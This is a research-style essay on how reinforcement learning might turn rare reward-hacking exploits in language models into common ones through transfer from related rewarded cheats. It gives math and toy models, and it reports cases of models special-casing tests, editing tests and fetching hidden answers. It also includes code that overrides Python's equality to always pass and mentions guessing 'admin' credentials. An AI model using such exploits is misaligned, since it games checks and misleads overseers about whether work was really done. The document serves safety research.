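# Conceptual Closeness of Rare Exploits in Pretrained Language Models

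## How reinforcement learning finds exploits, and why rarity seems to protect

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first pretrain it, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of writing well. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Scoring procedures have flaws, and a model can sometimes earn a high score through a flaw without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. An exploit is a specific way to reward hack, such as writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers.

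Some exploits turn up every few attempts, and others perhaps once in a million. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model outputs, so a very rare exploit seems unlikely to spread. The argument from conceptual closeness is that it might spread anyway. Pretraining text describes many cheats and loopholes, and a model may represent an exploit clearly as an idea while almost never carrying it out. If rewarding one behavior also strengthens others that the model represents in a similar way, an exploit could go from very rare to common without a gradual series of rewarded steps.

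### The training loop

At any point in training, the model defines a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, called the policy. In each training step, the training software takes a prompt, such as a programming problem, and samples a group of complete outputs, perhaps sixteen. Each output is called a rollout, and for a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) it may contain dozens of edits and test runs. A scorer gives each rollout a number, often 1 if the submitted program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The software subtracts the group's average from each score to get that rollout's advantage. It then adjusts the model slightly to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next step samples from the updated policy.

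Expert iteration, a simpler variant, clearly shows the dependence on sampling. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) drew five answers per prompt from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, kept the highest-scoring one, and trained the model to imitate the kept answers, repeating this for fifteen rounds. If none of the five answers used a given exploit, the model had no example of it to imitate.

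The same paper distinguishes two rewards. The true reward would measure what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the score that training uses. A model reward hacks when it gets high proxy reward and low true reward on a set of tasks. For a programming problem, the true reward might be whether the program is right for every valid input, and the proxy reward might be whether it passes ten particular tests. Training updates the model using only the proxy reward, so it reinforces a rollout that games the tests as strongly as a legitimate one with the same score.

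Training reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the model cannot otherwise solve, because the exploit's advantage depends on how the other rollouts in its group score. Suppose one rollout in sixteen passes by an exploit. If the other fifteen fail, the average score is 1/16 and the exploit's advantage is 15/16. If eight of the others solve the problem legitimately, the average is 9/16 and the advantage falls to 7/16. If all fifteen solve it, every rollout scores 1 and the advantage is zero.

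### Special-casing

Suppose a model must write a function that returns the median of a list, and it can see two tests, which check that the median of [3, 1, 2] is 2 and that the median of [4, 1, 3, 2] is 2.5. The following function passes both.

```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if xs == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
    return 0
```

The program has no method for finding a median. Given [5, 9, 7], it returns 0 instead of 7. But if the proxy reward is based on passing the two visible tests, it scores as well as a correct program. Writing code like this is called special-casing.

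Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, occasionally returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes edited the tests to match its own output, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. It typically tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging, and added a special case only after repeated failures, often with a code comment labelling it as one. Anthropic attributes the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing missed it because it was infrequent in normal use, but automated classifiers detected it in the training transcripts.

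*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found higher exploit rates after reinforcement learning, in four pairs of open models. It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a specific case of a link between training and later behavior, but words the link more cautiously than Anthropic did, saying that rewarded special-casing explains the later behavior "at least in part". The caution is reasonable, since Anthropic gives no figure for how often the model special-cased before reinforcement learning began. The case is good evidence that a flawed score can entrench special-casing, but it leaves open whether the behavior started out rare.

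Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives more recent figures. Anthropic had another model search the training episodes for cheating, defined as trying to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. This is related to special-casing but distinct from it. In a large family of agentic coding environments, about 0.06% of episodes earned reward by cheating, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for Anthropic's earlier models back to Claude Opus 4.6. Attempts were far more common. In the environments that the new model shared with its most recent predecessors, the search flagged roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and the new model had the lowest rate.

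At a rate of 0.06%, each million episodes would include about 600 rewarded cheats. Yet the rate stayed roughly level throughout training, so an exploit that occurs in training and earns reward does not automatically become common. Perhaps most attempts to cheat earned nothing, so training did not favor cheating on average, but Anthropic does not explain why the rate stayed level.

Exploit rates also vary widely with the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick outside test of newer Claude models on tasks with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. On one task, adding a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The author calls the work very tentative, but with a gap that large, calling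 an exploit "rare" is informative only if the prompts are specified.

### The argument from limited exploration

Rare exploits seem safe because training is unlikely to sample them. Each update raises or lowers the probability of rollouts in the sample. An exploit outside the sample has no score and no advantage, so the reward cannot reinforce it. In the loop described above, a language model's exploration, meaning its search through possible behaviors, happens only by sampling from its own policy.

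Limited exploration can keep training from finding extremely rare exploits, but it does little to prevent the discovery of merely uncommon ones. Let p be an exploit's behavioral probability, meaning the chance that the policy produces it on a given kind of prompt, and let N be the number of rollouts on such prompts. If p stays fixed, the chance that the exploit appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, a group of sixteen rollouts has about a 1.6% chance of containing the exploit, but a run of a million rollouts will contain about a thousand instances. If p is one in a billion, the same run has only a 0.1% chance of containing the exploit at least once.

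The barrier also depends on which model does the sampling, because an exploit that never appears when one model tries an environment can be well within its successor's reach. This happened in Anthropic's computer-use training, where a model operates a graphical desktop. A small fraction of the tasks opened on a login screen, but the prompt gave no valid credentials, and the scoring favored rollouts that guessed common ones such as "admin". Anthropic had tested its environments for exploits in advance but missed these, partly because it had used older, less capable models that could not find certain hacks, and partly because it had not retested older environments after improving its checks. It has since found that weaker models uncover more of the exploits when given substantially more computation and suitable prompts.

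All of this assumes that p stays constant, but training on other rollouts also changes the policy, which can change p.

### Stepping stones

The usual reply to the argument from limited exploration is that a rare exploit can gradually become common. A policy that earns reward for a modest cheat will produce that cheat more often, and a bolder cheat may be only a small variation on it. The modest cheat is then a stepping stone, an intermediate behavior that earns reward itself and makes the next behavior likely enough to appear in the rollouts.

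In an invented example, a coding model almost never tampers with test files, and its score is the share of tests it passes. On a hard problem, some rollouts add a legitimate branch for an awkward input, such as an empty list, and pass one more test. Later, some add a branch for an ordinary input only because the general method fails on it. That also raises the score, so training makes such branches more common, until a few rollouts consist only of a lookup table. By then the model routinely opens the test file to copy the answers. Changing an expected answer in that file is now closer to what it already does, and a rollout that does so passes another test.

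A chain like this works only if each step raises the reward. By contrast, an exploit might require five exact commands to overwrite the scorer's stored result, and earn nothing if any command is missing. A rollout with three of the five scores no better than a rollout with none, so training does not reinforce partial progress, and it is reasonable to expect this exploit to stay rare. Designers can also look for the early steps of a chain and remove them, for example by keeping the tests where the model cannot read them.

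### The argument from conceptual closeness

Conceptual closeness matters most for exploits that no such chain leads to. The argument has four numbered premises.

1. The model already represents the exploit, and behaviors related to it, as ideas. Pretraining put them there.
2. The exploit is rare mainly because the model is disinclined to produce it, and only secondarily because of anything the model lacks. A prompt that asked for the exploit outright would often get it.
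3. Training that rewards one behavior also raises the probability of other behaviors that share its representation inside the model.
4. Rewarding a common neighbor, meaning a frequent behavior that shares a representation with the exploit, can therefore make the exploit frequent enough to appear among the rollouts. From then on the exploit earns reward directly, and ordinary reinforcement takes over.

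Suppose the five-command exploit has a behavioral probability of one in a million. The expected number of occurrences in 100,000 rollouts is then 0.1, so it would probably never appear. Meanwhile, the model often special-cases with lookup tables, and training rewards it for that. Lookup tables and commands that overwrite a stored score have little in common as text, but both make a check pass without doing the work, and the model may represent them that way. If rewarding the lookup tables raised the probability of the five commands a thousandfold, the next 100,000 rollouts would contain the complete exploit about a hundred times, each with a full score. Training would not have needed to reward an attempt with only three of the five commands.

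The two arguments overlap, since one could call the lookup table a single long stepping stone, but they require different kinds of closeness. A chain of stepping stones needs behaviors that are close as outputs, so that a policy producing one occasionally produces the next. The closeness argument only requires the model to represent the behaviors similarly, even if the rewarded one belongs to a different task. Someone who checks an environment for a gradual path to an exploit could therefore correctly find none and still underestimate the risk.

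The parts of this argument come from several works, and no single author has set it out in this form. The closest early statement is from Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues, who in 2024 listed three ways a model may come to reward hack on a task. It may imitate human-written text that demonstrates the hack, discover the hack by accident in reinforcement learning, which then reinforces it, or learn to reward hack on other tasks and generalize to this one. They thought imitation and accident were quite plausible, but more likely to produce minor hacks. Human text may rarely demonstrate sophisticated and dangerous hacks, and a model may not easily "stumble into" them. It would have to explore strategically to find them before training could reinforce them. The researchers wanted to understand generalization to judge how likely that is.

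In the closeness argument, generalization accidentally produces the first instances of the exploit, and reinforcement makes them more frequent. The argument also requires less of the model, since none of its four premises involves strategy. In the 2024 account, the tasks share a kind of reasoning, such as working out how an evaluator will grade the answer, and training on several flawed tasks may most strengthen the reasoning that is rewarded on all of them. That would be one way for rewarded behavior to spread to related behavior. A shared representation might do the same without leaving any trace in the model's written reasoning.

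Their experiments provide little evidence about very rare exploits. Some of the more sophisticated hacks they built failed because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not carry them out even when prompted to. The argument does not apply to exploits that are rare because the model is incapable of them. The hacks they kept were so simple that models sometimes produced them without trying to misbehave. In the discussion below the post, one author was still "very uncertain" how much the generalization of reward hacking would matter in practice.

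Whether rewarding one behavior also reinforces conceptually close ones may depend on the model. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to produce any reward hacking with reinforcement learning. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize a propensity to hack from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized that propensity much more readily in EleutherAI's supervised fine-tuning experiments, which train a model to imitate given examples. If the suspicion is right, rarity may keep an exploit out of some models but not others.

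## What it means for an exploit to be rare, and what it means for it to be close

The closeness argument is about exploits that are conceptually close but that models rarely output. Testing it requires a way to measure both rarity and closeness, and each is harder to define than it seems.

### Behavioral probability

Many different outputs can carry out the same strategy. A special-cased median function might use a chain of `if` statements, a dictionary or a list of stored answers, with any variable names. Each exact text is extremely improbable, but so is each exact text of an honest solution. Behavioral probability adds them up. For a strategy S and a distribution D over prompts, it is

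p = Σₓ D(x) · Σ_{y ∈ S(x)} π(y | x)

Here D(x) is the chance of drawing prompt x, S(x) is the set of outputs that carry out the strategy on that prompt, and π(y | x) is the policy's probability of producing output y given x. If a million versions of an exploit each have a probability of one in ten billion, the exploit has a behavioral probability of one in ten thousand.

The sum depends on which outputs belong to S(x), which is often a judgment call. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced TRACE, a dataset of reward hacks in code in which about 39% of the examples fit more than one category. The most common overlap was between modifying tests and targeting particular test cases. Researchers who assign those examples to different categories will get different rates.

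Measuring how rare an exploit is becomes easier with a strict rule for what counts as one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways of fooling pytest, a common Python testing tool. It counts a program as a confirmed hack only if the program contains one of the three, passes the vulnerable test setup, and fails a stricter check that runs the solution on its own. The last two conditions matter because a program can contain exploit code that never runs, or that makes no difference because the solution is already correct. But the rule covers only those three exploits. Some models in the study also special-cased the tests, and those programs passed the stricter check because it used the same test inputs.

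Cheating rates also depend heavily on the prompt, as they did for the Claude models. In *hacktrace* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-8B, took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts under a neutral prompt with read-only tests. That was too few to train detectors on, so the researchers used prompts that permitted shortcuts. Prompts can lower the rate just as much. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave the larger Qwen3.5-27B problems with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It cheated in 27% of 60 attempts. Adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt cut the rate to 2%, but one further sentence, telling the model to disregard any rule that kept it from passing, undid most of the improvement.

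An average over prompts can hide very different patterns. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore works with the inner sum in the formula, the probability that one fixed prompt produces the behavior. It found that risk is often concentrated in the few prompts where this probability is highest. How the exploit is spread across prompts also affects training. Suppose p is one in ten thousand. If every prompt has that rate, then when the exploit appears, it will usually be the only one in its group of rollouts, and on a hard problem it will get a large advantage. If instead one prompt in ten thousand produces the exploit every time, all the rollouts in that prompt's group score the same, so every advantage is zero and training does not reinforce the exploit.

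### What sampling can show

The obvious way to measure an exploit's rate is to sample outputs and count the exploits. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no exploit in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. The largest p compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives a short derivation.

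If none of 10,000 samples contains the exploit, its rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a training run of a million rollouts would contain about 300 instances of the exploit. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion samples, none containing the exploit.

The bound also assumes that the researcher would notice the exploit. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If a detector catches only half of all exploits, the bound doubles to 6/n. Samples that share a prompt also provide less information than samples from different prompts. For example, 10,000 samples might be 100 rollouts on each of 100 prompts. If the exploit appears only on a certain kind of prompt, the relevant n is 100, and that kind could still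 make up 3% of the prompt distribution.

When an exploit's rate is below about 1/n, researchers learn almost nothing about that rate by counting how often the exploit appears in n samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the count is then nearly always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters for the closeness argument because a thousandfold increase would raise the higher rate to 10⁻⁷, at which a long training run might sample the exploit, while the lower rate would still be far too low.

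Statistical methods can go somewhat further. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful output for each of a modest number of prompts, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to the worst prompt in a much larger set. They transformed each probability p into −ln(−ln p). On that scale, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given value falls roughly along a straight line, and they extended that line to make the forecast. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse tests. The method assumes that both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. It also assumes the model is fixed, so a forecast made before reinforcement learning could be out of date after a few hundred updates.

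Other methods change how the samples are drawn. Importance sampling draws from a modified distribution where the behavior is more common, then corrects for the change. Another method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare stages and multiplies their conditional probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this method for rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling is computationally infeasible.

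### Three reasons an exploit can be rare

Even an exact rate leaves out why the exploit is rare. To use an exploit deliberately, a model must think of it, decide to use it and get it to work, so

p = P(considers it) × P(chooses it, once considered) × P(carries it out, once chosen)

Three invented models show how much this can hide.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the exploit | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.1 |
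| Chooses it once considered | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.1 |
| Carries it out once chosen | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| **Behavioral probability** | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Rate if the prompt describes the exploit | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| Rate if the prompt successfully requests it | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |

Model A almost never considers the exploit. Model B always considers it but almost always chooses not to use it. Model C sometimes considers it and sometimes tries it, but usually fails. Counting exploits under the original prompt cannot distinguish these models, however many samples are drawn. The last two rows show how prompts that describe or request the exploit could distinguish them, assuming that a description only makes the model consider the exploit and that a request also makes the model choose it.

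The second premise of the closeness argument is that the exploit is rare mainly because the model is disinclined to produce it. This is true of Model B but not of Model A, even though Model A would also produce the exploit on request. The distinction matters because no factor can exceed 1. If training only made a model more willing to cheat, the exploit rate could rise by up to 20,000-fold in Model B, but at most tenfold in Model C and twofold in Model A. For the exploit to become common, Model A would have to think of it more often. Model C would have to become more skilled, because even if it always thought of the exploit and chose it, it would succeed only once in 200 attempts.

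Some experiments partly separate these factors. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models named these exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But the trained models used the exploits extremely rarely on coding tasks when the prompt contained no hint. The researchers conclude that the models knew the exploits but lacked the propensity to use them. That is plausible, but a model that can name an exploit when asked about cheating may still not think of it while coding. In that case, it would resemble Model A more than Model B.

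Hu and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they gave models examples of another model's passing solutions, many of which contained exploits. With ten such examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used one of the exploits in 85% of its own solutions to new problems. GPT-5.5 and several small open models did so in less than 1% of theirs. GPT-5.5 is highly capable, so unwillingness is a likely explanation for its low rate. The small models may have failed to recognize or reproduce the exploits.

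A more direct approach is to read the model's written reasoning and count how often the model mentions, rejects or tries an exploit. Meek and colleagues label passages where a model explicitly declines to cheat, and counting these would help to identify a model like B. But the absence of an exploit from the reasoning is weak evidence that the model didn't consider it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found no explicit rationale in 28% of reward-hacking episodes. After reinforcement learning, two of the models in Hu and colleagues' study left the exploit out of their reasoning in nearly every confirmed hack. Estimating the first factor from that text would wrongly suggest that these models hardly ever considered an exploit they used regularly.

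*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trains separate probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal state) to detect whether the model judges a solution correct, whether it expects the solution to score well, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. Because the probes run while the model assesses a solution it has been given, they can track what the model recognizes, but not how often it would have come up with the exploit itself.

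### Three measures of conceptual closeness

Conceptual closeness is how nearly a strategy matches ideas the model already represents. There are at least three ways to measure it.

One way to measure closeness is by prompting, where an exploit counts as close if a small change to the prompt brings it out. A researcher might start with a neutral prompt, then add a vague hint, a general description and finally exact instructions, noting where the exploit first becomes common. There is no agreed unit for the size of a prompt change, and a prompt that contains the finished exploit tests little more than whether the model can copy it. The result also depends on which changes the researcher thinks to try. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the search for such changes by looking for realistic categories of user request that lead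 a model to break its developer's rules. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues) varies 12 features of a model's environment and estimates how much each one affects unsanctioned behavior, which puts different changes on a common scale.

Another measure of closeness uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers average the activations from examples with some property and from examples without it, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) obtained a direction for "shortcut" from just 60 pairs of contrasting sentences. Two strategies count as close if their directions have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers can measure this before reinforcement learning starts, and there is some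 evidence that the directions last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the same traits in the finished model.

The remaining measure is the effect of training, by which strategy B is close to strategy A if training on A makes B more common. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, on a number puzzle where they could cheat by overriding the program that checked the answer. It then tested them on ordinary programming problems, where they could cheat by hard-coding the visible tests. The cheating rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% to 41%. By this measure, hard-coding tests is close to overriding a checker, at least for that model.

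The three measures can disagree because each also depends on things other than closeness. Prompting results also depend on the model's skill and obedience. A model may follow an order to use an exploit that has little to do with anything it does unprompted, or refuse to use one that it represents very clearly. Activations can be similar for reasons unrelated to the strategy. Meek and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.35 between their directions for cheating and for declining to cheat. They suggest that both reflect a moment of decision, often just before the model acts. The effect of training depends on how long the training lasts and how much the second behavior can still increase. Training on A might also raise B much more than training on B raises A, whereas cosine similarity is symmetric.

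Only the first two measures can explain transfer. If "close" means that training on A raises B, then saying that B rose because it was close to A just repeats the observation. An explanation needs a measurement of closeness that does not depend on the result, preferably made before training, and a prediction that could have turned out wrong. Transfer observed in one model could be used to predict transfer in another, but that would show only that the pattern recurs, not what causes it.

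### Predicting the effects of training from activations

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) attempted roughly this kind of prediction. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some questions draw harmful answers much more often than others, and the researchers asked whether the model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions those would be.

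They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and asked them up to 1,414 questions, sampling 50 or 100 answers to each. Another model scored the answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100. They also recorded the activations that each question produced, without an answer, before the narrow fine-tuning. They measured how strongly these activations pointed along each of 150 random directions and fitted a linear model to predict the harmlessness scores from those 150 numbers.

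The predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. On the largest set of questions, after training on financial advice, the predictions had a typical error of about 20 points, compared with 26.5 for always guessing the average score. None of 200 refits on shuffled scores did as well. So a model's representation of a question before training contains information about how the model will answer afterward.

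This is weaker than the closeness argument needs. The directions were random, so the predictor never measured how close a question was to the training examples. It may have captured something simpler, such as some questions being more likely than others to get harmful answers. Fitting the predictor also required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it could not have forecast anything before fine-tuning.

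A separate analysis in the same paper did measure overlap with the training data. When a question's activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts, they also shifted in more similar ways during training. Overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in that similarity in a middle layer, compared with 3% for random directions, but only 26% in the final layer. However, the analysis measured changes in activations, and similar changes do not necessarily lead to equally harmful answers.

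The prediction experiments were also limited to one model family, one layer at a time, and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. All the training was supervised, with no rewards and no exploits. The large question sets are a strength, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that many studies use about fifty questions or fewer, which makes the measured rates sensitive to the choice of questions.

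A stricter test would require a forecast before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets up a similar task, in which the forecaster sees a model and a dataset and estimates the probability that fine-tuning will increase how often the model chooses misaligned answers by more than harmless training would. The equivalent for exploits would be to rank many held-out exploits by their measured closeness to one rewarded behavior before training the model.

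### Four hard cases

A recursive function calls itself on smaller inputs until it reaches the base case, which it answers directly. The first function below computes factorials correctly. The second is written just to pass a test that checks whether the factorial of 5 is 120, which it handles as a special case.

```python
def factorial(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 1
    return n * factorial(n - 1)

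def factorial(n):
    if n == 5:
        return 120
    return 0
```

A base case and a special case look similar as text because both compare the input with a constant and return a stored answer, but the base case is part of a general method and the special case replaces one. Rewarding base cases should do little to encourage special-casing if training generalizes by concept, but might do more if it generalizes by surface form. A series of intermediate behaviors could also connect the two, so an increase in special-casing would not by itself show which kind of closeness was responsible.

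Special-casing tests with a lookup table and praising the grader of an essay produce very different text, but both satisfy the check without doing the work. Meek and colleagues provide some evidence that models represent this similarity. They took a direction that separated cheating from declining in coding tasks, and pushed the model's activations away from cheating along it while the model answered prompts in ordinary language. Reward hacking on 309 such prompts fell from 42% to 28%. The prompts covered reward hacking in prose generally, not flattery in particular, and the push had to be several times stronger than in code. Pushing the other way also made characters in the model's short stories lie more often, so the shared idea may be as broad as dishonesty. That would put many strategies close to one another.

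**Overriding Python's equality operator.** When a Python test checks whether `result == expected`, the class of `result` can define how the comparison works. A program can exploit this by returning an object that compares equal to everything.

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

Overriding equality is conceptually close to special-casing, but the model has to know that the language allows it and realize that the test relies on equality. A weak model could therefore be close to the exploit in concept and still fail at the last of the three factors. However, low use does not prove a lack of skill. Hu and colleagues described this exploit to four models, along with two other exploits: ending the test program early with a success code and rewriting the test report. After reinforcement learning, the models mostly ended the program early. Overriding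 equality takes only a few lines, so they may have been able to do it but settled on an exploit that already earned full reward.

Suppose a scoring program has a bug that makes it record a pass whenever a submission prints exactly 4,096 characters and then crashes, and no one has ever written about this bug. Pretraining cannot have given the model a concept of it, so the first premise of the closeness argument fails for this exploit. No hint would elicit the exploit unless it revealed the bug, and the model's activations would contain no direction for it. The model may still have a clear concept of looking for bugs in a grader, and rewarding other cheats might make it look more often. Whether it then finds this bug depends on how many attempts it gets and whether the grader's responses provide any clues.

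## How rewarding one behavior makes another more likely

The closeness argument depends on its third premise, that rewarding one behavior also makes others more likely if the language model represents them similarly. A toy model simple enough to solve by hand shows how this could happen and how strong the effect must be to matter for a one-in-a-million exploit.

### A model with a few strategies

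Suppose that on each prompt the policy picks one of a few strategies instead of writing text word by word. Each strategy s has a feature vector f(s), a list of numbers that describes it. The model has one adjustable parameter per feature, and θ is the list of parameters. A strategy's score is the dot product θ · f(s): multiply each parameter by the matching feature and add up the results. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

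π(s) = exp(θ · f(s)) / Σ exp(θ · f(s′))

The sum runs over the strategies available on that prompt. The features represent what the model learned in pretraining and stay fixed during reinforcement learning, which changes only θ.

When training samples a strategy r with advantage A, it moves the parameters in the direction that raises log π(r) fastest. Taking the derivative gives

Δθ = η · A · (f(r) − f̄)

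where η is the learning rate and f̄ is the policy's mean feature vector on that prompt, weighted by probability. If r has more of some feature than the policy's average output does, a positive advantage raises that feature's parameter.

Now consider an exploit e on a different prompt, where the alternative is honest work h. The softmax denominators cancel, so the log-odds of e against h are simply θ · (f(e) − f(h)). One update on r changes them by

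Δ log-odds = η · A · (f(r) − f̄) · (f(e) − f(h))

This update can make the exploit more likely even if the exploit never appears in a rollout. This requires only that some of the features that distinguish the exploit from honest work also distinguish r from the average output on r's prompt. If no features are shared, the product is zero and the exploit's log-odds don't change.

For example, suppose the model has three features: passing the check without doing the work, using a lookup table, and overwriting a stored score. Honest work is (0, 0, 0), special-casing with a lookup table is (1, 1, 0), and the overwriting exploit is (1, 0, 1). Rewarding the lookup table raises the parameters for the first two features equally. The lookup table's score includes both of these parameters and the exploit's score includes only the first of these, so the exploit's score rises half as much.

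If each prompt offers only honest work and one way to cheat, the share of the gain that carries over is

c = (d_r · d_e) / (d_r · d_r)

where d_r is the rewarded behavior's features minus those of honest work on the same prompt, and d_e is the same difference for the exploit. The learning rate, the advantage and the number of steps all cancel out, so c stays constant throughout training. In the example, c is 1/2. It would be 1 if the lookup table had only the shared feature, and 0 if the two cheats had no feature in common.

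Honest work on both prompts can also share a feature, such as trying to solve the problem. If it does, training the model away from honest work on one prompt makes honest work less likely on the other. Every alternative then becomes more likely, including exploits that have nothing in common with the rewarded exploit. An exploit can therefore become more frequent after training on another one without being close to it.

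### A worked example

Suppose the exploit starts with a probability of one in a million, or −13.8 in log-odds. To reach 1%, or −4.6, its log-odds must rise by about 9.2. Suppose also that training on other prompts rewards a related behavior until its rate rises from 5% to 95%. That behavior's odds increase 361-fold, from 1/19 to 19, a gain of 5.9 in log-odds.

The table shows what happens to the exploit over the next 25,600 rollouts (100 training steps of 256 rollouts each) if its probability then stays fixed.

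| Share of the gain that carries over | Gain in log-odds | New rate per million | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 2.5% |
| Half | 2.9 | 19 | 0.5 | 39% |
| All | 5.9 | 361 | 9 | over 99.9% |

Even if the whole gain carries over, the exploit reaches only 0.04%, still 3.3 units short of 1%. Once the exploit appears among the rollouts, it can earn reward directly, so transfer does not have to supply the rest of the increase.

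Suppose that the model updates after every rollout and that each rewarded occurrence doubles the exploit's odds. Raising its probability from one in a million to 1% then takes 14 occurrences. The first takes a million rollouts on average, the second 500,000, the third 250,000 and so on, for a total of about two million. About half of those rollouts pass before the exploit first appears. If transfer first makes the exploit 361 times more likely, the total falls by 99.7%, to about 5,400 rollouts, even though transfer provides less than two thirds of the required increase in log-odds. A weaker effect per occurrence would increase both totals by roughly the same factor.

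This arithmetic also keeps an exploit's frequency nearly flat for a long time before it rises suddenly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and derives it from how the gradient evolves. Frequency alone would therefore show almost nothing until late, whether or not transfer was making the exploit more likely.

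The amount of transfer also depends on how far the related behavior has left to rise. One that starts at 50% and ends at 95% gains only 2.9 units, half as much as one that starts at 5%. Each update also has less effect as the behavior approaches certainty. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the corresponding formula for a single token (a word or piece of a word), which shows the same shrinking effect as the token's probability nears 1. The most helpful related behavior is therefore one that the model produces regularly during training but that is not yet routine.

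### Direct sampling, stepping stones and transfer

The same assumptions make it possible to compare three ways for the exploit to reach 1%.

With direct sampling, nothing makes the exploit more likely until the model happens to produce it. GRPO, a common algorithm, also divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that for a reward of 0 or 1, the average GRPO update from a prompt scales with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. This factor is 0.5 for an even chance and 0.001 for a one-in-a-million chance. In practice the average update is even weaker, because the formula uses the true success rate while training uses only small groups. With a one-in-a-million chance and sixteen rollouts per group, 99.998% of groups would contain no success and produce no update.

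When the behaviors leading to an exploit are themselves rewarded, a model can reach the exploit in stages. Suppose the exploit is three steps away from normal behavior, and each step appears in 1% of rollouts once the previous one is standard. If the first step earns extra reward, it becomes standard in about 200 rollouts. The second takes about 200 more, and by then the exploit itself appears in 1% of rollouts. If the second step earns nothing extra, the exploit appears in only one in 10,000 rollouts after the first step becomes standard, and the wait grows to about 20,000 rollouts.

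With transfer, the related behavior takes about 50 rollouts on its own prompts to go from 5% to 95%. Most of the wait comes after that, while the exploit is still rare.

| Route | Exploit's rate when its own rewards begin to matter | Rollouts needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Chain with every step rewarded | 1 in 100 | 400 |
| Chain with one step unrewarded | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 |
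| Transfer of half the gain | 1 in 53,000 | 105,000 |
| Transfer of the whole gain | 1 in 2,800 | 5,400 |

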